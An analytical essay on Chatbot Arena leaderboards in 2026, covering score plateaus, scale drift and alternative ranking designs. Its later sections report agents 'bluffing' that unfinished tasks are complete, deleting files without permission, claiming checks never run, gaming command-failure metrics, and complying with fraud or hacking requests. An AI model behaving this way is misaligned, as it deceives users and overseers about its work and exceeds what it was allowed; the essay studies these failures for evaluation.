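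Subtracting percentage points eventually stops working. Subtracting the 17.8-point drift up to August 2024 from the 9% that Gostev reports for the top models would leave a negative share of rejections. A correction based on odds would avoid this problem, but it would need its own test. The operators also have to keep showing old models, which uses up votes, and companies eventually withdraw their snapshots. OpenAI's gpt-4-0314 last appeared in a recorded battle in June 2024. Open-weight models are safer references because an arena can run them indefinitely. A stricter method would also fix the questions, by having people judge the same saved answers to the same prompts every few months.

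Even if the correction were perfect, the uncorrected figure would be better for someone choosing a chatbot today, who wants to know whether it meets today's needs. Measuring progress since 2023 requires the corrected figure, and the researchers recommend publishing both. Developers face the same choice when they train models on old verdicts, because an answer that people marked as acceptable in 2023 might well have failed a year later.

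## Do flat scores at the top mean that progress has stalled?

Claude Opus 4.6 led Chatbot Arena's text ranking in March 2026 with 1,502 points. Claude Fable 5 led in early September with 1,507. A five-point gap means that Fable 5 should win 50.7% of the votes against Opus 4.6. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all released new models in between, so someone who follows AI through this ranking might conclude that progress had stopped.

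### The top score since 2023

In Arena's full published history of its leaderboards, the average score of the five best text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 in early 2026. Forecasters had earlier fitted a straight line to the leading models' scores, with a slope of about 159 points a year. The leading models of mid-2025 scored above that line, but during 2026 the top score fell well below it. The last column of the table gives the line's prediction for a leading model released on each date.

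| Date | Leading text model | Score | Linear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,451 | 1,437 |
| 5 December 2025 | A Google model, almost certainly Gemini 3 Pro | 1,491 | 1,459 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,502 | 1,503 |
| 2 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,509 | 1,563 |
| 6 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,507 | 1,579 |
| 29 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,528 | 1,602 |
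| 29 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 1,615 |

The 2025 scores come from LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* and a list by Arena. The March score comes from Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* (2026), which copies the rankings, and the August score comes from IT之家. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon entered with 1,528 points on 29 October and had the same score on 22 November. Arena's own page for 22 November and IT之家's table for the following week both give 1,527, a difference too small to matter.

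The top scores were flat for only part of the year. The leaders in the table stayed within seven points of each other from March to September. Then, according to 杨, Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in late September with 1,509 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed it four days later with 1,525.

All these steps are small when converted to win rates. In early September, IT之家 listed Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,505 points, two behind Fable 5, so Fable 5 should win 50.3% of votes between the two. Carbon's 1,528 was 23 points above Opus 4.6's score, which corresponds to a 53% win rate. Between early December 2025 and late November 2026, the top score rose by 36 points, enough for the new leader to win 55% of votes against the old one. If the straight-line trend had continued, it would have won about 71%.

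### The scale has moved too

Arena's scale has changed since 2023, so an old score can't simply be subtracted from a new one. OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1,201 in December 2023. In November 2026 it ranked 307th, between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (278th) and a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B (314th). Those two models scored 1,317 and 1,280 on a list from around September. The same GPT-4 model must therefore score roughly 80 to 115 points more than it did in 2023.

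So part of the long rise in published scores comes from an upward shift in the scale, and the 2025 changes in method are a likely cause.

Comparing models on a single list avoids most of this problem. In November 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was 24th, between a model with 1,488 points and one with 1,484. That puts it 167 to 208 points above GPT-4, which came out 32 months earlier, a gain of 62 to 78 points a year. Gemini 4 Carbon came out just over eleven months after Gemini 3 Pro and is 39 to 43 points above it, a gain of 41 to 46 points a year. By this rough measure, the pace slowed by between a quarter and a half, much less than the fall from 159 points a year to 36 that the published record suggests.

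The comparison has its own weaknesses. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when it came out, so starting from it makes the earlier pace look slow. GPT-4 also left the site in 2024, so its distance from today's leaders is measured indirectly, by adding up gaps through other models. Carbon's score has an interval of ±10 points, which alone could change the estimate of the recent pace by a quarter.

Within 2026, the scale looks fairly steady. If Gemini 3 Pro was the leader in December 2025, its score has fallen by only 3 to 7 points since. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 points in August and 1,503 in late November. So the flat top scores are not caused by Arena moving the scale down.

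One change to the data probably made a plateau in scores less likely. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. It noted that these battles included more long, hard and coding prompts, and it counts only their decisive votes. Harder prompts should separate good models better, and leaving out ties widens the gaps between scores.

A list of record scores also tends to include lucky ones, because a new model can take the lead with relatively few votes. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max entered at 1,496 points in August after 3,327 votes. A month later it had 1,480 points after 13,346 votes. Gemini 4 Neon had 1,518 points on Arena's list of 18 November and about 1,512 four days later. Carbon had only 4,255 votes at the end of November, slightly fewer than the week before, so it had apparently stopped collecting them. Argon's 1,520 points are a more reliable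 estimate of the top score because they come from 28,856 votes.

### Six Anthropic models within six points

The argument for a plateau is that if a new model were much more useful to people than an old one, it should win clearly.

Anthropic's newer models do not consistently score higher than its older ones. In late November, IT之家 listed Opus 5.5 with 1,507 points, Fable 5 with 1,504, Opus 4.6 with 1,503, Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 with 1,502, and Opus 4.7 with 1,501. Opus 4.6 is the oldest of these six, and voters cannot reliably tell it from the newest. Opus 4.8, released at the end of May, had only 1,482.

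IT之家 describes this part of the ranking as deadlocked, but it doesn't claim that AI has stalled. In August it wrote that Chinese models were still closing the gap with the best foreign ones, partly because Qwen 3.8 Max had entered the top five. Concluding from the flat scores that progress has stalled assumes that models with equal votes are equally capable. That assumption is risky. In IT之家's November tables, the highest-ranked Chinese text model was 39 points behind the leader, which means it would still win about 44 of every 100 votes against it, but IT之家 described a clear gap between Chinese models and the leaders on the ranking for agents.

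### Other tests over the same months

AI models made large gains in 2026 on tests that do not ask voters for their preferences. One is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve all of the puzzles, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The model's arena score that month was 1,502, the same as the leader's in March.

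Voters also rated Google's newer models higher, but the models improved far more on other tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same set of tests on many models, combines the results in its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon 53 points on the index and Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which came just over seven months earlier, 30. A month after Argon, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Carbon 59 points on version 5 of the index, though the change of version may explain some of the difference from Argon.

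OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Argon's 53 points on the index, but no OpenAI model appeared in the arena's top 15 in November. The 15th model had 1,493 points, so Argon led GPT-6 Astra by at least 27 points and should win at least 54 of every 100 votes between them. That lead is as large as the gap between first and tenth place in the arena.

On longer office-type tasks, four models rank in nearly the reverse of their text arena order. On AA-Briefcase, which tests agents on knowledge work, Artificial Analysis gives 1,678 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 1,659 to Meta's Muse Wonder, 1,609 to Carbon and 1,483 to Argon. In the text arena, Carbon was first, Argon second, Muse Wonder fourth and Kimi K3.1 Pro 27th.

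These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI progress as a whole has stalled, but they are weaker evidence about everyday chat. Someone who wants a kinder email gains nothing from a model that solves more puzzles. Developers can also train for a well-known benchmark, just as they can tune for votes. Models may have become much better at difficult tasks in 2026 but hardly better at the things most people ask in an arena.

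### What the explanations predict

The top text score could stay level for at least five reasons, and Arena's other rankings help distinguish between them. Within the text arena, it ranks models separately on coding prompts and on expert prompts. It also has separate rankings for web development, in which models build pages and apps, and for agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks.

| Explanation | Coding and expert prompts | Web development and agents |
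|---|---|---|
| Several models already answer everyday prompts well | New models pull ahead | New models pull ahead |
| Voters cannot see differences in hard work | Level, if voters only read the answers | New models pull ahead where the result is visible |
| Rivals have converged on one style | Small gaps between rivals, but new models beat old ones | The same |
| A relative scale cannot rise when every model improves | Level | Level |
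| Chat quality has really slowed | Level or slow | No clear prediction |

More than one of these explanations may be true. Rising voter standards are an unlikely one, because voters who became stricter still preferred the stronger of two models about as often as before.

### Two rankings for code

The web-development ranking rose steeply while the text ranking hardly moved.

| Date | Top text score | Top web-development score |
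|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,491 | 1,518 |
| Early August 2026 | 1,509 | 1,705 |
| Early September 2026 | 1,507 | 1,797 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,527 | 1,822 |

The first web-development score is from LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) and the others are from IT之家. The total rise of 304 points means that the November leader would win 85 of every 100 votes against the leader of the previous December. By 19 June the top score had reached 1,654, according to Arena (2026).

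IT之家 warns readers against comparing scores from different rankings, since each has its own voters, prompts and scale. But within the web-development ranking, older models kept roughly the same scores while new ones passed them, so the scale did not simply drift upwards. Between August and November, Qwen 3.8 Max went from 1,668 points to 1,671, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 went from 1,676 to 1,658.

The September figure was partly luck. GPT-6 Astra entered at 1,797 (±24) and later settled at 1,764. But two newer Anthropic models finished November above 1,800.

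Two models can be nearly tied in the text arena and far apart in the web development arena. Kimi K3 ranked second for web development in early August, but in late November Claude Fable 5.2 led it there by 164 points, enough to win 72 votes in 100. In the text arena, Fable 5.2 led it by 14 points, enough to win 52 votes in 100.

That difference might only mean that code is harder than chat. The text arena's coding prompts help to check this, and scores on them were level. IT之家's September table listed Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 at 1,552 points and Fable 5 at 1,551. Opus 4.6 had led the overall ranking in March, and by September no newer model had passed it on coding prompts.

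Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 are the clearest comparison because IT之家 listed both under the same names in both rankings in the same week of August. Fable 5 led by 6 points on coding prompts, which means 51 votes in 100, and by 69 points on web development, which means 60 votes in 100. When Fable 5 first entered the code ranking in June, Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that it had a larger lead, 98 points, over a reasoning version of Opus 4.7.

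Voters may therefore miss improvements in code that they only read, because a mistake in a block of code is easier to overlook than a missing button or broken menu in a running page. This would also explain why voters' choices are such a poor measure of mathematical ability when they cannot check the answers.

Two other differences between the rankings complicate this. Web-development tasks involve tools and several steps, so they are longer than most coding prompts in a chat, and newer models may be better mainly at long tasks. Voters also see how a web page looks. Arena publishes style-controlled scores for text, vision, search and documents, but not for web development, so some of the rise may come from prettier pages. An arena could separate these causes by showing voters the same programs both as code and running, and automatically checking which program works.

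### Agents and experts

Arena's ranking for agents opened in June 2026 and relies less on preference votes. Arena calculates a net improvement for each model from signals in real sessions, such as whether users confirm that a task is done, whether they praise or complain, and how often they correct the model. Claude Opus 5 led on 13 August with +12.19% (Arena, 2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 led in late November with +27.44%.

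The rise may have been smaller than it looks. On 30 September Arena changed how it scores corrections, partly because the old method gave the newest models no credit for making fewer mistakes. It changed another signal in October. Figures also fall as the models being compared change. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from +20.35% on an earlier Arena list to +19.12% in late November, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro fell from +3.74% to +1.05%.

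Comparing models on a single date avoids this problem. In late November, Fable 5.2 was more than 8 percentage points ahead of Opus 5.5, with intervals of about 3 and 2 points, but it was 5 points behind in the text arena. On Arena's ranking of agents for coding, GPT-6 Astra was fifth and Gemini 4 Argon was 15th, though Argon was second in text.

The evidence on expert prompts is thinner. A machine-written summary by traeai reports that GPT-5.5 did exceptionally well on expert tasks and mathematics, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strong in nearly every major category and Gemini 3.1 Pro led in creative writing. This suggests that models rank differently on harder prompts, but not that new models are widening their lead on them. The modest fall in rejections that Gostev found for medicine, finance and law could mean that models still had plenty of room to improve in those fields, or that voters in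 them had become more demanding.

### No ceiling, but little room

An arena score has no upper limit, whereas a score on a 100-question benchmark cannot rise once a model answers every question correctly. If a new model won 90 of 100 votes against today's leader, it would score about 380 points higher than the leader.

The arena's relative scale doesn't explain why text scores have stayed level. Relative scores do stay roughly level in a chess club where all the players improve together, because each still wins as often as before. But most models in the arena do not change, and the regression keeps their old votes, so a model that voters preferred to them by a wider margin would score higher. The web-development scores confirm this, since they rose by 304 points on the same kind of scale.

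In practice, though, easy prompts can leave little room for a better model to gain. Once two models both find the stray spaces in the order sheet, the user can only choose between them on tone or layout, or call a tie. Suppose that a new model gives a clearly better answer on 10% of prompts and wins all of those, and that votes on the other 90% split evenly. It wins 55 votes in 100:

win rate = 10% + (90% ÷ 2) = 55%, or a lead of about 35 points

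That is close to the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon. If the share of prompts that separate the models fell to 5%, the better model could win every one of them and still lead by only 17 points. A modest lead can therefore come from a large improvement on hard prompts or a small improvement on all of them.

Arena now introduces its text ranking with the question of which model is "best at everyday chat", and voters reject both answers in only about 9% of battles among the top models. Both facts fit the idea that many prompts have become too easy. The flat scores on coding prompts fit it less well, unless most of those prompts are also easy for the leading models. Refitting the scores using only prompts that older models often got wrong would test the idea. If newer models pulled ahead on those, easy prompts would be the main cause of the plateau.

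Similar style is a weaker explanation. It could make votes between rival companies' models less predictable by giving voters fewer reasons to prefer one. But the six Anthropic models with level scores all come from the same company, so convergence with Google's or Meta's style cannot explain why Fable 5.2 doesn't beat Opus 4.6. Bakshi and colleagues found that scores understate gaps between related models, but enlarging a gap of a point or two by a fifth or a third would still leave it under three points. Gaps are also wider in web development, where 77 points separated first place from tenth in late November, compared with 26 in text.

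### Has everyday chat slowed?

A real slowdown in chat improvement would explain the flat text scores at least as well as easy prompts do. Developers may have spent 2026 on coding and long tasks and done little to improve how models explain a tax form or plan a week of dinners. The flat text scores and rising agent scores would then both be accurate.

Gemini 4 Argon passed a group of models that had scored about 1,505 points for months, so neither the prompts nor the voters had imposed a fixed limit there. According to 杨, it did well in twelve languages, coding, following instructions and creative writing. It is harder to tell whether Google improved the substance of the answers or their appeal. Artificial Analysis attributes Argon's gains on its own index to fewer made-up facts and better performance on agent tasks. Voters often miss made-up facts, and the text arena doesn't test agents,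 so neither improvement fully explains why voters liked Argon.

The Anthropic models remain the strongest evidence of a slowdown. Fable 5.2 is far better than its predecessors at building web pages, completing tasks and solving puzzles, but ordinary users do not prefer its answers to those of Opus 4.6, and they may be right that the answers are no better. A researcher could test this by giving both models the same thousand everyday prompts and paying specialists to check the answers, with time to look up facts and try out the advice. If the specialists also rated the models equally good, the family's chat answers would have stopped improving. If they clearly favoured Fable 5.2, the voters would be missing an improvement.

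Until someone does this, we can conclude only that preferences between leading chatbots changed little for about half a year, then shifted modestly towards Google's models, while capability at coding, agent work and abstract reasoning kept rising, in some cases very fast. Answers to most people's everyday questions may have had little room to improve, or voters may have missed the improvements.

### When scores rise faster than capability

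An arena can also exaggerate progress. A rise in the top score can have three sources:

rise in score = capability that voters notice + more pleasing answers + changes to the scale

The rise in scores therefore overstates capability whenever developers get better at pleasing voters, as may have happened with Meta's tuned Maverick and with Grok 4.1. Choosing the best of many private variants, a practice Singh and colleagues criticised, can add to the overstatement.

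This raises doubts about arena scores in 2025, when leading models scored above the old trend. Persuasive answers are one possible cause, but scores on independent tests also rose faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of data as over the two before, with the pace changing around April 2024. It estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Better models therefore probably account for at least some of the extra arena points in 2025. The index can't show how many, because it doesn't measure how pleasing an answer is.

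Tuning for pleasing answers could also help explain the plateau that followed. Developers can learn fairly quickly to use headings, a warm tone and a suitable length, and after that they have little more to gain from them. If these changes had added 50 points a year while developers were learning, the top score would afterwards rise 50 points a year more slowly, even if capability kept growing at the same rate. No one has shown that this happened, but because it could have, a slowdown in scores after a period of tuning isn't enough to show a slowdown in capability.

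Arena's historical data include text scores with and without style control, which allows a partial test of whether style contributed to the plateau. If leading models' scores rose faster without style control than with it in 2025, and the gap then stopped growing, length and formatting would account for part of both the rise and the plateau. The test would miss the effects of tone and flattery, which style control doesn't adjust for.

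## Can an arena be built to measure more than what pleases?

The user with the broken order sheet could vote only on what she saw. The neat answer put a zero wherever a price was missing, which made the total too low, and she had no reason to suspect an error. An arena might do better by finding voters who would notice such errors, letting voters work with the answer for longer, or recording the outcome instead of asking for an opinion. Companies tried all three in 2025 and 2026. That order sheet is a fair test of each design because the answer was wrong but confident and well laid out.

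### Hard questions from expert users

In November 2025 Arena launched Arena Expert, a text ranking that counts only the hardest prompts from expert users. Local AI Master, a website of AI guides, reports that these make up 5.5% of all prompts and that Claude models tend to gain points in this ranking. A month after the launch, Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the expert and general scores of 139 models and concluded that expert prompts are a good way to tell the best models apart.

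Ranking models only on expert prompts makes their scores less precise. If 5.5% of a model's 10,000 votes are on expert prompts, its score is based on 550 votes, and its confidence interval grows from about ±7 points to about ±30.

An expert is also more likely to spot a mistake. In a talk for AI Engineer, Arena's Peter Gostev said models still do badly at satisfying expert users. This fits the idea that experts notice more, though they may also ask for more. But a question can sound expert even if the person asking it couldn't check the answer, as when a patient pastes in a scan report. Real experts also vote after the same quick read as everyone else.

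Scale AI knows more about its voters. For an analysis of 108,176 comparison prompts, Scale Labs took users' latest job titles from their résumés and had a language model sort them into 12 professions. An operator with such records could use only nurses' votes to score answers to nursing questions, but it still wouldn't know whether the nurses had looked anything up.

### Comparisons in the middle of a chat

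Scale's arena, SEAL Showdown, changes the timing of votes by collecting them while people use the company's chat application for their own purposes, with whichever model they like. The application occasionally offers a comparison, which users can decline before they see any answers. If they accept, it shows the current model's next reply beside a challenger's, with both names hidden. The chat then continues from the reply they preferred, so their choice affects the conversation for at least a few turns.

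Scale AI allows one account per verified person, and 95.3% of comparisons come from people who made fewer than 20 each. Only 12.4% of the prompts are about coding. Most are ordinary questions, small talk and requests for text, and a language model rated the majority as answerable with a high-school or undergraduate education. Although most of the prompts are ordinary, 88.6% of the voters have a college degree.

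Like Chatbot Arena, Showdown adjusts for length and formatting in its Bradley–Terry regression. It also adjusts for loading time and whether a model was already part of the conversation. With these adjustments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led Chatbot Arena that autumn, fell from first to fourth on Showdown. Adjusting for length alone was enough to produce the drop. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat took first place, followed by Claude Opus 4.1.

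Chatbot Arena also adjusts for length, so the adjustment can't be the whole reason the two sites disagreed about Gemini. The sites have different users and prompts, and they calculate the adjustment differently. Showdown uses the difference in tokens between the two answers, while Chatbot Arena divides that difference by their combined length.

Unexpectedly, answers that took longer to load won more often. Scale suggests that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, it makes sense to remove the effect, but models that reason before answering need more time. Claude Opus 4.1 tied with its reasoning version before the adjustments and led it by 26 points afterwards, although reasoning versions of Claude did better on difficult prompts. The adjustment may have removed some of the benefit of thinking, a problem that adjusting for length also has.

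The order sheet would probably pass this test. Its owner might later ask for a monthly summary and notice that the sales look low, but she would already have voted. The regression would lower the score of a model that habitually pads its answers, but it would leave her mistaken vote in the data.

Scale sells training data, so a record of what people prefer is obviously useful to it. It promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the ranking, or closely similar data collected in the past 60 days. This is stricter than the policy at Arena, which shares conversations with developers, but Scale can still pass on similar data once it is more than 60 days old.

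### Experts who check the answer

The most direct remedy is to pay competent people to check the responses. Surge AI audited arena votes and found fault with about half of them. In 2026 it launched its own ranking, Antidote, whose raters are experts such as lawyers, doctors and engineers. They use prompts from their own past, often weeks old, so they may already know how the matter turned out. They read every word, open the citations and run the code, and can spend hours on a single response.

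In one of Surge's examples, a user asked how to repair dopamine receptors. One model gave a densely formatted essay with links to medical studies after every claim. The studies were real, but raters in pharmacology and neuroscience found that they had nothing to do with the claims. In another example, a rater asked for small towns near an office in upstate New York and found that most of the recommended restaurants did not exist. Voters on an ordinary arena would have had trouble catching either fault, since they seldom seem to open links.

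Of these designs, Antidote is the most likely to reject the faulty order sheet, because a rater who knew the right total would compare it with the new one. But Surge's case for the ranking rests on examples it chose. In its announcement, Surge doesn't report how many raters or comparisons it used, how often the experts agreed, or how the order of models differs from Chatbot Arena's. Surge also has a commercial interest in discrediting volunteer votes, as it did in its audit.

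Surge also promises some things that checking can't deliver. It wants to know which answer a person would still be glad of a month later, but its experts can only predict that unless the outcome is already known. Their verdicts also include taste, such as a dislike of prose crowded with metaphors. Surge is confident that its raters know when a model is flattering them, but participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called a flattering chatbot objective. Experts may be better at recognizing flattery, but someone would have to test that.

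Time is the larger obstacle. By Lee's formula, it takes about 1,050 decisive verdicts to separate two models when one wins 55% of the time. At half an hour each, that is about 525 hours of expert work for one pair. An arena with millions of votes could save expert time by having experts check a random sample of those votes, which would show how often voters are wrong and whether their errors help some developers more than others.

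### A fact check alongside the vote

In July 2026, Arena added an optional version of its text and search rankings that combines votes with the results of automated fact checks, which have a weight of 25%. In each battle, the answer whose claims are more likely to be true wins the factual comparison, and a wider margin counts for more. An answer that makes no claims beats one with false claims and ties with one whose claims are true.

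In the simplest case of two models, the combined result is roughly a weighted average:

combined share = 75% × share of votes + 25% × share of factual comparisons

A model that wins 52% of the votes and 40% of the factual comparisons has a combined share of 49% and loses its lead. A model with 65% of the votes keeps its lead even if it wins only 30% of the factual comparisons, because its combined share is 56%. Arena writes that models which are not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". That is about right while the leading models are nearly level in votes, but a very popular model could make many false claims and still rank first.

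When Arena raised the weight on factual accuracy, OpenAI's and xAI's models generally rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply. The factual check changes the ranking in a way style control was not designed to, because it tests answers for errors rather than adjusting for their length and formatting.

It would still miss the fault in the order sheet. The answer correctly explains that the new formula shows a zero when it finds no match, but no web search will reveal that a zero is the wrong thing to show. The setting is also off by default, so most readers see the ranking without it.

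### Scoring the work instead of the answer

Arena made a bigger break with voting in its ranking of agents. A user hands one unnamed model a whole job, such as building a website or repairing a program, and the model works on it with tools. Arena (2026) counted 160,480 such tasks in a single week. There is no second answer to compare. Arena instead collects signals from the session and works out how much each model improves them:

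net improvement = average outcome with this model − average outcome with an average model

If users confirmed 60% of one model's tasks as done and 50% of the average model's, the first model would score +10 points on that signal. The comparison is fair because the site picks the model for each session at random. If users chose their own, skilled programmers might favour one model and raise its score. Recent sessions count for more, and the overall index is the plain average of the signals.

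The number of signals had fallen from five to four by November, when Arena (2026) described them in its guide to agent mode. The table shows how each signal would apply to an agent that edits the order sheet but leaves the total too low.

| Signal | How Arena scores it | Result for the faulty sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The user's last approval or disapproval of the task | Success, if she approves the neat total |
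| Praise vs complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbers complaints in her messages | Success, if she writes that it looks great |
| Steerability | Whether the agent's replies satisfy her or need correcting, with repeated corrections counting more | Good, because she corrects nothing |
| Bash reliability | How often the agent's typed commands fail through its own mistakes | Good, because every command runs |

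A confident wrong result can therefore do well on all four. But a session can give the user more time than a battle does to notice the error. Some sessions run to hundreds of turns, and if the owner notices the low total while she is still working, she can withdraw her approval and complain. An error that she discovers after closing the session doesn't affect the score.

The choice of signals also affects the ranking more than the single index shows. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers more than a million sessions, Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 158 points on November 22, but Sonnet was 8 points ahead on task completion alone. Fable's lead must come mostly from the other three signals. Someone who only wants the job finished may not care about those, especially since the typical task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet.

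Developers can tune for these signals as they can for votes. A warmer agent might earn more praise. An agent could also run trivial commands to dilute its failures, since the command score now counts failures per command. If 5 commands in 100 fail, adding 100 that cannot fail would halve the rate. Arena has already found flaws in its own scoring. Its first steerability score gave models that made more mistakes more chances to earn credit for fixing them, and its old rules for failed commands missed some errors and flagged some commands that had worked.

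The most worrying way for an agent to score well is bluffing, Arena's term for leaving part of a job undone and presenting the result as complete. Arena observed agents doing this, and if the user believes the agent, all her signals are positive.

### An index of misconduct

In October 2026 Arena introduced a second index, the Alignment Index, which compares what an agent did with what the user allowed and what the agent reported. It checks for unauthorised actions, which go beyond the user's request or permissions; false attributions, which credit the user with something that the evidence contradicts; and deceptive completion, which means claiming that a task is complete when it isn't. The first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best. Arena reported that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission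 or claimed checks they hadn't done.

Under this index, a false report can count against an agent even if the user believed it and approved the work. If the agent tells the owner of the order sheet that it compared every price with the price table, but the record shows that it never opened the table, that should count as a failure. An agent that filled the gaps with zeros, checked nothing and said only that the errors were gone would be harder to fault, because a grader would have to work out the correct total. The index is therefore better at catching false reports than honest mistakes.

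Serious cases are uncommon, so they are hard to count. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. If Arena's 90,000 sessions were spread evenly across models, each model would have about 3,300. A true rate of 2% would then produce about 67 cases, and chance alone could move the measured rate between about 1.5% and 2.5%. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of the honest sessions would add about 33 false cases, raising the count by about half.

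An agent could score well on the Alignment Index by asking permission for every step and reporting its results vaguely. Users would probably find that tiresome, so checking the ordinary agent index as well gives readers some protection. Arena also has a commercial interest in the subject. It introduced the Alignment Index on the same day it announced a $200 million funding round, and it sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks.

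### When AI models do the grading

People can't read 90,000 sessions or check two million claims, so these designs use AI models for some of the judging. Arena uses a language model to decide whether a failed command was the agent's fault, and search agents to check facts. This can bring back the biases that the designs are supposed to remove. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do, and Bharadwaj and colleagues had found that chatbots acting as judges favor flattery more than people do.

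The risk of rewarding pleasing answers is higher when a grader chooses the better of two essays, which leaves plenty of room for taste, than when it decides whether an agent opened a file. Arena's AutoEval scores, which it introduced in July 2026 to rate models before enough votes arrive, are among the riskier cases. They come from reward models trained on arena preferences, so a confident wrong answer that wins votes should also get a high AutoEval score. Arena suggests using the scores to pick the most promising models from a large pool before a live test. That would make it easier for a developer with many variants to find the one voters like most.

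For some questions, though, users' votes are misleading, because someone who asks an agent to help with a scam will prefer the one that helps. On December 3, 2026, Arena published a safety ranking that uses real requests but no votes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). Arena took 735 requests for help with things like fraud and hacking from 180,000 conversations and ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models in a sandbox without internet access. Other AI models judged whether the 15 models had helped.

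On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. They complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of the requests. In 29.5% of cases, a model started to act before refusing, but a voter who saw only the final message would have thought it had simply refused. The ranking can't yet be used to judge much about the best-known chatbots, because it leaves out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and the tests had no real users who could argue back.

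### Rankings that readers can weight

Even accurate votes give a misleading average if the prompts differ from the reader's own. Jung and colleagues sorted the 135,634 votes they studied into 8 broad subjects, 53 categories and 400 narrow topics. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development. The question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" came up 205 times. The researchers then built a tool that lets readers choose the kinds of prompt they care about, weight each one and see how the ranking changes.

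Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles with model B on code and 45% on everything else. If code makes up 30% of the prompts, A wins 49.5% overall and ranks just below B. A programmer who gives code 70% of the weight would see A win 55.5% and rank first. Both rankings are valid, each for its own mix of prompts. Ten practitioners tried the tool, and their comments suggest that it helped them question the overall ranking. The study did not test whether they went on to choose better models.

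Rankings on narrow topics rest on few votes. Spread over 400 topics and 53 models, the 135,634 votes give each model about 13 battles per topic. Using the 53 broader categories instead raises that to nearly 100, which still leaves an interval of about ±70 points. The extreme case is ranking models for a single prompt. In the dataset that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes for this case, different pairs of models almost never answer the same prompt, so any such ranking has to use votes on other prompts.

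Arena now splits its agent ranking into work, coding and chat, and shows the cost of a typical task. These views help readers interpret the votes but don't make the votes more accurate. The same is true of publishing raw and style-adjusted ranks side by side, or using frozen models to correct for rising standards. Readers can reduce error somewhat by giving more weight to tasks whose results voters can see, such as working web pages. But a ranking based only on spreadsheet questions would still measure what people preferred, and would include votes from people who accepted a total that was too low.
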